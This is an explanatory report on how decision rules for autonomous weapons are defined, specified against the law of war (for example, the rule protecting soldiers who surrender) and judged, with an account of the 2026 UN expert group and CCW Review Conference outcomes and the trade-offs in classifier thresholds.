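# Decision rules for military robots that can use lethal force: how they are built and judged, and why the work is getting harder

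## What a machine decision rule for using force is

A close-in weapon system is a gun with its own radar that a warship carries as its last defence against missiles. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers its final two kilometres in under seven seconds. A sailor has no time to approve each burst, so crews can switch the gun to a mode in which it fires by itself. Before firing, its software checks whether a radar track meets the criteria for an incoming missile, which engineers and officers set long before the ship sailed. If a friendly helicopter also meets those criteria, the gun will fire on it.

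A machine's decision rule is whatever part of it determines whether it uses force in a given situation. Engineers can write the rule as code, train it from examples or, in the oldest designs, build it into a spring. A constraint is a part of the rule that forbids force under stated conditions. For example, a constraint may stop a ship's gun from ever firing on a bearing where another ship of the fleet lies. Soldiers follow rules too, but they can hold fire when they see that an order no longer fits the situation. A machine has only what people put into it beforehand, and people cannot foresee everything it will meet.

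### Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons

Most discussions start from American definitions. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once switched on, "can select and engage targets" without further action by an operator. (To engage a target is to attack it.) A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator". The ship's gun is autonomous even while a sailor watches it, ready to switch it off, because the gun still picks the target. The directive calls this arrangement "operator-supervised" and treats it as a kind of autonomous weapon.

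An operator who sees a column of enemy tanks on a reconnaissance feed might launch a homing missile that locks on to them only once it is in flight. The directive counts this missile as semi-autonomous, provided that the crew's tactics make it as likely as possible that the chosen tanks are the only targets in view when the seeker switches on. The same missile would be an autonomous weapon if it had a longer range and were instructed to find any tank of a certain model in the next valley. The directive requires a "specific target group" to be a particular formation, flight or flotilla, and states that a model of tank is not one. The seeker and warhead can be identical in both cases, because the classification depends on whether a person selected particular tanks or only described a type of tank.

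The line is hard to draw in practice. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, written after a White House memorandum ordered an update of the directive, describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not specify whether a person has still selected the targets if the drones then hunt the tanks down one by one. An outsider also cannot tell from the hardware which category a weapon belongs to. A 2021 UN report described the Turkish Kargu-2 drone attacking retreating forces in Libya without a data link to an operator, and some analysts called it fully autonomous. The manufacturer disputes this and says that a human operator carries out its strikes.

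Some also dispute the American wording. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, sort the rival definitions into two camps. Under the "standard" view, which the Pentagon shares with the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and Human Rights Watch, a weapon is autonomous if it selects and attacks targets by itself. This includes land mines and missile interceptors that have existed for decades. "Demanding" views also require some sophistication. Britain's Ministry of Defence used to reserve the term for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", a standard so high that the ministry could say it had no such weapons and planned none. The scholars Taddeo and Blanchard require a machine that can change its own internal states, and perhaps its own rules, to pursue a goal.

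Lundgren and Wood object that definitions of this second sort settle in advance that autonomous weapons are unlawful, because a weapon that rewrites its rules in the field could hardly pass the legal review that new weapons need. This is a good objection to definitions that require self-rewriting rules, but a much weaker one to definitions that require "changing internal states", which any computer with a memory has.

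States agreed on a common wording only in September 2026, in a UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons. The group's text describes "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can identify, select and attack a target, "in a way that results in loss of life", without intervention by an operator. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), had "functionally integrated combination" instead. According to *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an analysis on the international law blog EJIL:Talk!, the change matters. Engineers integrate the parts that a weapon needs in order to work, whereas a distant sensor, an analysis program and a missile battery may operate together for one attack and regroup for the next. Nobody can list the parts of such a weapon in advance, which makes it harder to review. Lundgren and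 Wood also find the new text too broad, because an interceptor built only to hit missiles can still kill people with falling debris.

The New Indian Express reported in *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that states agreed in November 2026 to open a path towards an international agreement, with the United States and Russia reluctant to make it binding. Delegations will probably argue over the wording again. The standard view is more useful for studying decision rules, because a mine and a drone with a camera share the same basic structure, which is easy to see in the mine.

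### From sensor reading to attack

That structure is a cycle. Sensors produce data about the surroundings. Software, or a mechanism in older designs, assigns the data a label such as "missile" or "tank". The rule then determines whether the label and any other conditions permit force. The weapon acts, which changes the surroundings, and the sensors start again.

Article 36's *Target profiles* (2019), a discussion paper from a British group that scrutinises weapons, contrasts this cycle with ordinary gunfire. A commander who orders an artillery strike chooses where and when a shell will land, while one who activates a sensor-triggered weapon chooses what kind of thing it will strike and learns where and when only afterwards. That choice takes the form of a target profile, the set of sensor readings that the machine treats as a target. A profile rarely matches exactly what people mean to hit.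 If it consists of the heat of vehicle engines, it covers delivery vans as well as enemy armour. Engineers can narrow the profile, but then the weapon will not attack real targets whose readings fall slightly outside it.

In skeleton form, a typical rule looks like this:

$$\text{attack} = (\text{match} \ge \text{threshold}) \wedge (\text{no constraint applies}) \wedge (\text{mission limits hold})$$

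The match measures how closely the readings fit the profile. The mission limits, which people set before launch, restrict the area, time, target type and number of attacks. All three conditions must be true together. Listing them separately shows why better recognition solves only part of the problem. A classifier can correctly label a tank while its crew is climbing out with raised hands. The attack would still be unlawful, and a sharper camera would not prevent it unless the rule contained a condition about surrender. In the directive, an "unintended engagement" is an attack on something that commanders or operators did not mean to attack. The term also covers civilian damage beyond what the law, the orders and the commander's intent allow.

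### What the law and the commander require

The law of war, or international humanitarian law, consists of the treaties and customs that limit how wars are fought, and it places its duties on people. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) states that those who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must themselves determine whether it is lawful, and cannot delegate that to a machine. A decision rule is therefore a tool with which people meet or fail to meet their own legal duties.

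Distinction is the duty to attack only fighters and military objects. Some objects, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships, are military by nature. Others become targets because of how people use them. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then returns to carrying passengers. The bus looks the same throughout, so a target profile based on its appearance is wrong for part of the day. People are even harder to classify, because a soldier who is wounded or surrenders gains protection at that moment. The ICRC wants states to limit autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature and to ban those triggered by the presence of people.

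Proportionality bans attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. It applies even when the target is plainly military. Distinction permits an attack on a tank whether it is in an empty field or beside a crowded market, but proportionality may forbid the attack beside the market. The law does not specify how much civilian harm a given military advantage can justify, and the value of destroying one tank depends on the rest of the battle, most of which the machine's sensors cannot detect.

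The duty of precautions requires feasible steps to verify targets and reduce civilian harm. With an aimed shot, a commander checks one target at one time. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon does not know which object it will strike, so the ICRC concludes that the check must cover every strike the weapon could make, anywhere in its area and at any moment while it is active. This is feasible only if the area is small, the time short or the target profile narrow, so meeting the duty depends largely on the limits set for the mission.

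Rules of engagement are a commander's orders on when force may be used during a mission. They stay within the law and often allow less force than the law does. For example, the law lets a soldier attack an enemy fighter on sight, but a patrol during a ceasefire may have orders to shoot only if someone shoots first. These orders can change overnight, so people need to be able to revise a machine's decision rule quickly without altering the parts that must never change.

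### Five machines and what their rules leave out

The land mine has the shortest rule. In Article 36's illustrative figures, a common anti-personnel mine tests whether more than about 10 kilograms presses on it, and an anti-vehicle mine might use 150 kilograms. The rule doesn't test anything else, such as whether the person is a soldier or a child, whether the vehicle is a tank or a tractor, or whether the war ended ten years ago. Anyone can understand this rule and predict its output for any weight, but that doesn't make it a good rule, and many states have banned anti-personnel mines.

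The rule for the ship's gun is based on how an object moves, chiefly its speed, distance and heading as measured by radar. It leaves out who launched the object and what lies beyond it in the line of fire. These omissions are tolerable mainly because few things approach a warship at the speed of a missile, civilians are seldom near, and a sailor can stop the gun. The ICRC finds that most autonomous weapons in service today likewise attack objects such as missiles or radars, in places without civilians and under live human supervision.

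Israel's Harpy, in use since the early 1990s, is a loitering munition, a small aircraft that circles over an area searching for radars and then dives on one with its warhead. Its rule tests whether a radio signal matches that of an enemy radar, which is a fairly safe sign of a military object. But the signal doesn't show what is near the transmitter, so a radar beside an apartment block matches as well as one in the desert. The munition also flies over ground that its users may not have seen for hours. The rule therefore meets the requirement of distinction (attacking only military targets) more easily than that of proportionality (avoiding civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military gain).

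A drone that searches an area for a class of object tests an image instead of a signal. Just Security reports that, according to Ukrainian intelligence, Russia deployed such a weapon, the V2U, in February 2025. It reportedly uses AI to find, select and attack targets without radio contact. A rule of this type tests whether part of the image resembles, say, an armoured vehicle. Resemblance is weak evidence of the vehicle's status, because it may be a wreck, it may have changed sides, or medics may be using it to evacuate the wounded. The rule accounts for a person standing next to the vehicle only if someone included a condition about bystanders.

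Software that assigns targets to many drones sits one level up. The American company Anduril sells a platform, Lattice, that coordinates teams of its Altius drones under one operator. The drones can recognise and track targets by themselves, though the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each attack. An assignment rule checks which drone is close enough, which has fuel left and which target matters most. It doesn't check whether targets are labelled correctly, so if a faulty sensor identifies a bus as a troop carrier, a flawless assignment can still lead to a disastrous attack. The rule also ignores cumulative harm unless someone adds a running total, so it could allow twenty strikes that each look acceptable alone but together cut off a town's water.

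### Four sources of growing difficulty

The rules in this series test more and more conditions, yet they become harder to trust because their surroundings no longer prevent the cases they leave out. The most obvious problem is that the surroundings are more varied. Each additional yes-or-no fact relevant to the decision (is the vehicle moving, is anyone near it, does it carry a medical sign) doubles the number of possible situations. Ten facts give 1,024 combinations, and thirty give over a billion. No test programme covers a billion situations, so the rule will have to work in cases that nobody tested.

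The machines also have more possible actions than a mine, which can only explode or not. A drone can wait, circle for another look, choose a different target or go home, and its rule has to rank these options. Early choices limit later ones. For example, a drone that uses fuel on a second look may be unable to reach the next target. When a second look is feasible, the duty of precautions raises the question of whether the rule should have required it.

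Testing also gets harder as more machines interact. Ten drones form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. Any pair can produce a result that neither drone would produce alone, and testers will not find it by examining a single drone, however thoroughly. For example, one drone's strike may send people running into a street that another has just classified as empty.

Finally, designers use more learned components, parts of the software whose behaviour comes from training data rather than written instructions. A reviewer can read the mine's threshold, or the line of code that sets a minimum speed for the gun's targets. An image classifier may hold millions of numbers, and usually no single one stands for "ambulance". The ICRC worries most about systems that keep learning after activation, because the rule in the field may then differ from the one reviewers approved. Article 36 would prohibit weapons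 that can change the conditions under which they apply force.

These difficulties compound, but people can offset one by reducing another. For example, a learned classifier used only over open sea is probably easier to vouch for than a hand-written rule used in a town.

### Where the question came from

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, raised the problem with the US Army Research Office in 2006. Communications of the ACM's *Ethical Robots* reports that the office granted $300,000 over three years, far less than Arkin's earlier defence grants, and that he thought the amount might reflect the defence department's level of enthusiasm. The first year was spent surveying military people, roboticists and policy makers, the second on a design, and the third on a working demonstration. The central part of the demonstration checks a proposed attack against prohibitions before the robot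 may fire.

In *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a broader study paid for by the US Navy, Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) defined a robot as a powered machine that senses, thinks and acts. They argued that a military robot should break the laws of war and the rules of engagement less often than human soldiers do, but need not be ethically perfect. They thought this standard seemed low but was profoundly important, and that programming a robot to comply might be harder than it first appears. They also noted that the Pentagon's plan for unmanned systems up to 2032 did not contain the word "ethics".

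Lin and colleagues also rejected the common belief that a robot does only what its programmers told it to do. That belief was reasonable when one person could write and understand a whole program. Teams now write programs with millions of lines that no member knows in full, and the parts can interact in ways nobody has tested, so no individual can predict with certainty what a given command will do. The programmers' good intentions are therefore weak evidence of how the machine will behave. Large programs can still be fit for dangerous work. Airliners fly on them, and their engineers test the parts, restrict how the parts can affect one another, and monitor the whole in service. In 2008 the argument concerned code that people had written line by line, where a reviewer could at least find the author of a puzzling passage and ask what it was for, but a reviewer cannot do this for a learned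 component.

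## Writing down what the law of war requires

Diplomats wrote the law of war for people to read, so engineers cannot load it directly into a machine. Someone must first turn each duty into a specification, a statement exact enough for programmers to build from and for testers to check the machine against. A component trained on examples also needs a specification, because someone must label the examples and decide which outputs count as failures.

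### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule ties a consequence to a fact that anyone can check, such as whether a car is exceeding 50 kilometres an hour. A standard, such as "drive with reasonable care", sets a general requirement, and people have to judge whether particular conduct meets it. The law of war contains both. The ban on attacking a hospital that displays a red cross looks like a rule, and a programmer could write it almost word for word as "if the emblem is visible, hold fire". The ban on "excessive" civilian harm and the duty to take "feasible" precautions are standards.

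The hospital rule also covers hospitals that don't display the emblem, because the emblem makes the protection visible but does not create it. A hospital can lose its protection if fighters use it to harm their enemy, for example by shooting from its windows, but only after a warning that, where appropriate, sets a reasonable time limit. Because the time limit must be "reasonable", the exception to the rule includes a standard.

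A drafter can avoid the exception by making the constraint stricter than the law and forbidding attacks on anything that bears the emblem, whatever happens inside. The armed force then gives up some lawful attacks, such as one on a sniper at the hospital window, but gets a condition that the robot can check with a camera. An unmarked hospital needs another solution, probably a list of coordinates that people compile before launch and keep up to date. In much of this drafting, a checkable rule replaces part of a legal standard and people still apply the rest. This approach works worst for proportionality, which requires comparing civilian lives with military advantage, because the two have no common unit.

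### "Do not attack a person who has surrendered"

A recruit can learn this duty in one sentence. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that sets out much of the modern law on attacks, protects anyone who is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. Fighters are out of the fight once the enemy has them in its power, once they clearly express an intention to surrender, or when wounds or sickness leave them unable to defend themselves. The protection lasts only while the person commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. As a logical condition:

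$$\text{protected} = (\text{captured} \vee \text{surrendering} \vee \text{incapacitated}) \wedge \neg\,\text{hostile act} \wedge \neg\,\text{escape attempt}$$

This is short enough to look finished, but sensors report very little of it.

| What the machine must establish | What sensors can supply | Does a sensor report it directly? |
|---|---|---|
| A person is present | Shape, heat, movement | Usually |
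| The person has raised both hands, dropped a weapon or shown a white cloth | Camera image | Yes, at close range in good light |
| The gesture expresses an intention to surrender | Only the gesture itself | No |
| The intention is clear in the circumstances | Nothing | No |
| Wounds or sickness prevent self-defence | Posture, stillness, body heat | No |
| The person is already in the attacker's power | Positions of friendly troops | No |
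| The person is committing no hostile act | Movement, gunfire, radio signals | Gunfire yes, most other acts no |
| The person is not trying to escape | Direction and speed | The movement yes, its purpose no |

A camera records a posture, while the law turns on the intention behind it. Soldiers also raise their hands to climb out of a hatch or to wave to a comrade. A motionless figure on the ground may be unconscious, and so protected, or asleep, and so a lawful target. Someone who drops a rifle and walks forward is probably surrendering. Someone who drops it and runs back towards friendly lines is retreating, and the law permits attacks on retreating troops. (The report of a drone attacking retreating forces in Libya therefore did not, by itself, describe an unlawful attack.)

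Signals can also conflict, as when one soldier in a trench holds up a white cloth while two others keep firing. The law protects the soldier with the cloth but allows attacks on the others, so the machine must identify who is surrendering and determine whether its weapon can hit the other two without hitting the one surrendering. Some fighters fake surrender in order to kill, which the law forbids as perfidy. This makes observers warier of later surrenders, but the law still protects soldiers who surrender honestly.

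If a machine judged each of the formula's five conditions correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, it would get all five right only 77% of the time, though not every mistake would change the verdict. The specification must also settle what the machine does when it cannot tell whether a condition is met. If it holds fire whenever a person might be surrendering or wounded, it will hardly ever attack anyone, because even a soldier lying still behind a wall might be wounded. If it holds fire only when it detects a clear gesture of surrender, it will attack a wounded soldier who cannot lift an arm. Any setting in between allows some of both errors. Whoever picks the setting is making a legal judgement, even if the software represents it as a number between 0 and 1.

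The treaty adds a test of what the attacker knew, forbidding attacks on people whom the attacker recognises, or "in the circumstances, should" recognise, as out of the fight. That test fits a soldier who is looking at the target. When a machine attacks alone, the circumstances could be those of the machine, whose camera may have recorded the white cloth, or those of the commander who activated it an hour earlier. The ICRC's view that people must make the legal determination themselves suggests that the commander's circumstances are the relevant ones. The commander would then need good grounds, before launch, to expect the machine to detect a surrender made later.

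### Schieman's three obstacles

Arkin, the roboticist whose project started the field, argued that armies should build such machines if they would follow the law more reliably than soldiers do. He pointed to a US Army survey in which soldiers back from Iraq expressed permissive attitudes towards abuse and torture. Schieman (2022), in *LAWS and the Law*, accepts the goal but argues that following the law is much harder than it looks, because people do it without noticing how. Schieman identifies three obstacles, and the surrender example shows that some are more serious than others.

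The law of war mixes different kinds of rules. Some are so concrete that anyone who understands them knows how to apply them. Schieman's example is an instruction to a simple computer to write 0 and move the tape if the value is 1. Others are abstract, like "treat people with respect", and imply countless concrete rules that nobody has listed. Computer instructions are concrete, and an operating system may need around 100 million lines of them. Rules also differ in whether they forbid, require or only permit an action.

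The surrender rule combines several of these kinds. The ban on attack is a prohibition. The duty of precautions, which may call for a second look, is an open-ended requirement. The clause on hostile acts restores a permission to attack, not an order to do so. A programmer who writes "if hostile act, then attack" has turned that permission into a command and removed the option of waiting. This is probably the most manageable of Schieman's obstacles. If constraints can only forbid force, and a separate part of the decision rule has to supply the positive reason for an attack, then the end of a prohibition cannot trigger an attack.

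The second obstacle is that words shift in meaning. Additional Protocol I requires "all reasonable precautions" in operations at sea and in the air, and Schieman points out that the rule's effect depends on the word "reasonable". How strictly that word is read determines whether the rule is very restrictive or requires almost nothing. Research that Schieman cites found that people judge reasonableness by social norms and context, so the meaning may differ between communities. A parent's instruction "don't hit people" has the same weakness, since the parent probably means to allow hitting back when somebody is hurting the child.

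In the surrender rule, the meanings of "clearly" and "hostile act" shift. It is not obvious whether one raised arm clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or whether a soldier who raises one hand and talks into a radio held in the other is committing a hostile act. Language models now use these terms fluently, which removes part of the obstacle, but fluency does not resolve a disagreement between two competent military lawyers about the raised arm. Someone with legal authority has to choose which reading the specification adopts.

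The last obstacle, which Schieman calls the global reasoning problem, is that nobody applies legal rules one at a time. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid killing enemies "treacherously". Lawyers generally read this as a ban on assassination in wartime, and the US Army's 1956 manual adopted that reading, but someone who read only the sentence would be unlikely to reach it. Interpretations also change over time, and a lawyer has to reconcile each new application with past cases.

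Surrender depends on the wider situation in the same way. Suppose leaflets dropped the night before told soldiers to surrender by walking north along a road with their rifles slung upside down. A soldier who does this is surrendering, even though he hasn't raised his hands or a white flag. The machine could recognize this only if someone at headquarters had given it that information. A better camera wouldn't help, because the missing information isn't in view. This makes the global reasoning problem the hardest of the three to solve.

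Schieman also considers the objection that a machine doesn't need to follow the law as long as its behaviour complies with it. A model trained on many examples of lawful conduct might hold fire at the right moments without containing any statement of the rule. Schieman has some sympathy for this view and grants that such machines might leave everyone better off, but replies that the model would learn something that only resembles the rule. For example, it might learn not to target civilians other things being equal, instead of never to target them, and because the model is opaque, nobody could tell which version it had learned.

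Part of this reply rests on a philosophical theory in which an agent follows a rule only if accepting the rule explains what the agent does. That distinction matters little to a surrendering soldier, who only needs the machine to hold fire. The practical part of the reply is stronger. Tests with a thousand images of raised hands are good evidence of how a machine will respond to raised hands, but weak evidence of how it will respond to the man with the slung rifle. Schieman wrote in 2022 that trained networks struggle when inputs differ even slightly from their training data. Newer models generalise better, but good behaviour on the test cases still doesn't establish which rule a model has learned.

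### Orders that change between missions and allies

Even a perfect translation of the law would be an incomplete specification, because commanders add rules of engagement. Schieman gives an example from counter-insurgency campaigns. The Geneva Conventions protect medical vehicles that carry the red cross or red crescent, but rules of engagement have often let soldiers attack unmarked civilian vehicles, even ones that appeared to be giving life-saving care, because fighters had used such vehicles to recover weapons and intelligence. Schieman considers these orders legally justifiable but notes that the vehicles seem to serve the purpose for which the law protects medical transport.

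A drafter could write the constraint as "never attack a vehicle that carries the emblem", which matches those orders, or as "never attack a vehicle that is evacuating wounded", which matches the purpose of the law and demands much more of the sensors. Both are defensible, and the next commander may want the other one. The usual engineering answer is to separate what must stay fixed from what may change:

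$$\text{permitted attacks} = \text{lawful} \cap \text{allowed by national policy} \cap \text{allowed by the mission's orders}$$

In this arrangement, new orders can only remove attacks from the permitted set, so a last-minute change before a mission cannot make the machine less lawful.

Some new orders, though, depend on a fact that the machine cannot establish. For example, if ceasefire orders allow shooting only when someone else shoots first, the machine must detect who fired first. If engineers never built that ability into the machine, they cannot add it by changing a setting, and the commander would have to leave the machine behind.

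Each combination of settings is also, in effect, a different decision rule. Three options for target type, four for when force may begin and five for distance from buildings make 60 versions, and a commander may urgently need one that nobody has tried.

Coalitions make the problem harder because allies have accepted different treaties. Shortly before the UN group adopted its report, Turkey said for the record that it is not a party to Additional Protocol I and that the report's duties apply to each state only to the extent of that state's own obligations, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The United States is not a party either, although it accepts many of the same duties as customary law. Allies also define terms such as "hostile intent" differently in their orders. A coalition could load the strictest combination of rules into every machine, but that might permit few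 attacks. If each ally loaded its own rules instead, identical drones over the same town would behave differently, and troops on the ground could not tell which rules a drone overhead was following.

### What the UN expert group adopted

Common international wording would reduce these differences. The expert group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the group adopted by consensus a set of "elements of an instrument". The elements are not binding, but Russia, China and the United States did not block them, so they show how much of a specification these governments can accept.

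The final text, as quoted by EJIL:Talk!, begins by characterising the weapons as any combination of weapons and other components that "is capable of" finding and attacking a target with deadly results without an operator intervening. According to the United Nations transcript, the Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, said shortly before adoption that the group understood these words to refer to what a system can do, whatever purpose its designers had in mind. The chair also distinguished a "specific group of targets", such as a formation that the attackers themselves have identified, from a category within which the machine chooses. A weapon that chooses within a category is still covered by the characterisation. The American directive makes a similar distinction between particular tanks and a type of tank.

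EJIL:Talk! observes that relying on capability could make a sensor or an analysis program count as part of an autonomous weapon simply because it can feed data to one. States might then have to put equipment that is not itself a weapon through the legal review that new weapons require.

The other elements are easiest to follow in the GGE on LAWS's rolling text, a draft from December 2025, though the group changed parts of it before adoption. The draft affirms that the law of war imposes duties on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". It repeats existing bans, such as the ban on attacking civilians, and prohibits using autonomous weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances.

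That ban is a standard. In the surrender example, it would forbid sending a weapon among infantry if the commander cannot predict whether the weapon will hold fire when they surrender. But the draft sets no numerical limit on how often the prediction may be wrong, so two reviewers with the same test results could reach opposite conclusions.

The draft also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The chair had asked delegations whether the law always requires direct control while a weapon selects and attacks, or whether people can exercise control beforehand, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* relates. The measures in the December draft mostly suit control beforehand. States should:

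- keep the weapons under a responsible chain of command, in which a person assesses the legal obligations;
- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks;
- ensure that the system cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning;
- ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can disable or destroy itself;
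- confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

These limits come closer to rules than the ban does, because a tester can check whether a weapon stops after the permitted number of attacks or shuts down at the edge of its area. But the draft doesn't specify the numbers, so a state that allowed 500 attacks over a month would still meet the requirement to set a limit.

Further duties apply from the weapon's development through its use. States should review its legality, and review it again after any change that significantly affects how it identifies, selects and attacks targets. They should test it in realistic simulations of the places where they expect to use it, and train operators to understand what it can and cannot do. The draft also calls for steps against bias in training data and against automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. It requires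 states to investigate incidents that may have broken the law. National approval procedures have to turn these duties into tests. The draft report of July 2026 went further in one respect, according to the ICRC, by requiring that the weapon's functioning be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. If national rules kept the explainability requirement, it would affect learned components most.

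Some of this changed in the final week. The automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records Austria's later complaint that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. The requirement for human control was one of the contested parts. In another United Nations transcript, a delegation defends the concept of human control as necessary for determining who is legally responsible when an attack breaks the law. By the last evening, Turkey was referring to "control and human judgment", where the December draft had "human judgement and control". The new order may matter because "human" now clearly describes only the judgement, and a government could argue that software is allowed to exercise the control.

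Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the final report did not reflect all the group's progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

### The Red Cross's two additions

The ICRC also considered the elements a good enough starting point but wanted two more provisions. One would prohibit autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The other would restrict use to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and warships. Earlier drafts contained a restriction of this kind, which the July draft dropped.

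The organisation's main reason for the ban on targeting people resembles the surrender example. It struggles to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians or on wounded, sick or surrendering fighters. It adds that police forces might acquire them, although human rights law allows force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals might also acquire or modify them.

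Both provisions replace standards with rules. A reviewer can check whether a list of target types includes people without deciding what "clearly" means in "clearly expresses an intention to surrender". Restricting targets to objects that are military by nature means the machine does not have to determine how people are using a bus or a bridge at that moment.

Neither provision removes the surrender problem entirely, because a tank's crew can surrender while the vehicle still matches its target profile. The provisions also would not protect civilians standing next to a tank. The rules would prevent militaries from using an autonomous weapon against an ordinary truck carrying ammunition, or against soldiers in open desert with no civilian for 50 kilometres, even where the attack would be lawful.

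### Whether existing law is enough

Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that the law of war already applies fully to weapons that use AI. Its delegate saw no convincing argument for further restrictions or prohibitions and expected the weapons to reduce harm, according to the United Nations transcript. Russia agrees that human control is important but wants each state to decide what form it takes. The United States preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Turkey also opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty, and said that nothing in the work should require states to share source code or training data.

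This position has some merit. The bans on attacking civilians and on excessive harm apply whatever the weapon, and many of the adopted elements repeat them. The ICRC argued that its additions were needed so that the text would "not merely restate" the law. A treaty that only restated the law would change little. If machines later became better than soldiers at recognising surrender, a ban written now could also remain in force after the weaknesses that justified it were gone. Russia's claim that the weapons reduce harm is much weaker as it stands. Its delegate offered no evidence, and the claim could be true of a missile interceptor at sea but false of a drone in a town.

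Most governments at the conference took the opposite view, that existing law was not designed for automated decisions about targets. Jurist reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. At the preparatory meeting, Austria had warned that a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine the law. Anyone writing a single specification for a coalition faces this problem. General standards can work among soldiers who share training and can ask a lawyer, but a specification must fix an interpretation beforehand, and under existing law each state may fix a different one. The case for a treaty is therefore strongest where it would set specific limits or numerical values.

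Support for negotiations had been growing. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) put the number of supporters at more than 70. During the November conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98, but that figure includes states that were only open to negotiating a binding instrument.

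### The November 2026 Review Conference

The convention's parties decide by consensus, so in practice each has a veto. Their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. It gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument. States will decide only after the drafting whether the instrument will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

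*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 was weakened over a week of talks. Løvold favours a treaty, and the account of the closed meetings relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors. The proposal had majority support at the start of the week, but by Thursday evening its main terms were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday it became a "framework protocol", an idea that hardly anyone present could explain, and then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning the text still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

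Jurist reports that the Swiss presidency called the outcome a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. The expert group now has its first mandate to draft an instrument, but any party can still keep the ICRC's two rules, or any numerical limits on missions, out of the text.

Until at least the end of 2028, people who write specifications will probably work from existing law, national policy and a list of elements that no state has to follow. A government can still adopt the ICRC's two rules for its own weapons without anyone else's consent. Løvold concludes that states wanting binding rules will have to pursue them outside the convention, where Russia and the United States could not block a treaty but could decline to join it.

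## Recognising who and what may be attacked

A specification only helps if the machine can recognise what the specification allows it to attack. This makes distinction a classification problem. A classifier takes in sensor data and outputs a class, such as "tank" or "bus", and a confidence, usually a number between 0 and 1. The decision rule forbids force when the confidence is below a set threshold.

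A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of a hundred objects it labels with 0.95 confidence, about 95 should be labelled correctly. Learned classifiers are often overconfident, and engineers can check calibration only on labelled examples, so a classifier that is well calibrated on a test range in summer may not be in a snowbound town. A classifier can also assign only the classes in its training data. One trained on "tank", "lorry" and "bus" may label a combine harvester a tank with high confidence.

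### What a higher threshold costs and who should set it

Raising the threshold means fewer attacks on the wrong objects but more missed targets. A tank that a drone does not attack may shell a village an hour later. The commander may also order artillery fire on the same spot instead, which could endanger more civilians than a drone strike would have.

A simple calculation shows what a threshold implies. Let $p$ be the true probability that the object is a lawful target, $H$ the harm of attacking a wrong object and $M$ the harm of missing a right one. Attacking has the lower expected harm only if

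$$p > \frac{H}{H+M}$$

A threshold of 0.95 treats a wrongful attack as 19 times as bad as a missed target, and a threshold of 0.99 treats it as 99 times as bad.

The law does not set the ratio. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt but doesn't specify how much doubt. When Britain ratified the treaty, it declared that it understood this to mean "substantial doubt" that remains after the attacker has assessed the available information. No classifier outputs complete certainty, so a specification has to set a numerical threshold for doubt, which the treaty's drafters never had to do.

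Engineers can measure how many targets each threshold would miss, but they have no authority to decide how many wrongful attacks are acceptable. It is probably most defensible for a national authority, with legal advice, to set a minimum threshold for each type of target and setting. Commanders could then raise that minimum for a mission but never lower it. The minimum for attacking a missile over open sea could reasonably be much lower than for attacking a vehicle in a town.

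### When lawful targets are rare

Suppose a drone examines 1,000 objects, of which 10 are lawful targets, and its classifier is right 95% of the time on both targets and non-targets. On average, it flags 9.5 of the 10 targets and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990 objects, which is 49.5. So only 9.5 of the 59 objects it flags, or about 16%, are lawful targets. If the drone attacked everything it flagged, it would hit about five wrong objects for every lawful target, even though its classifier is right 95% of the time.

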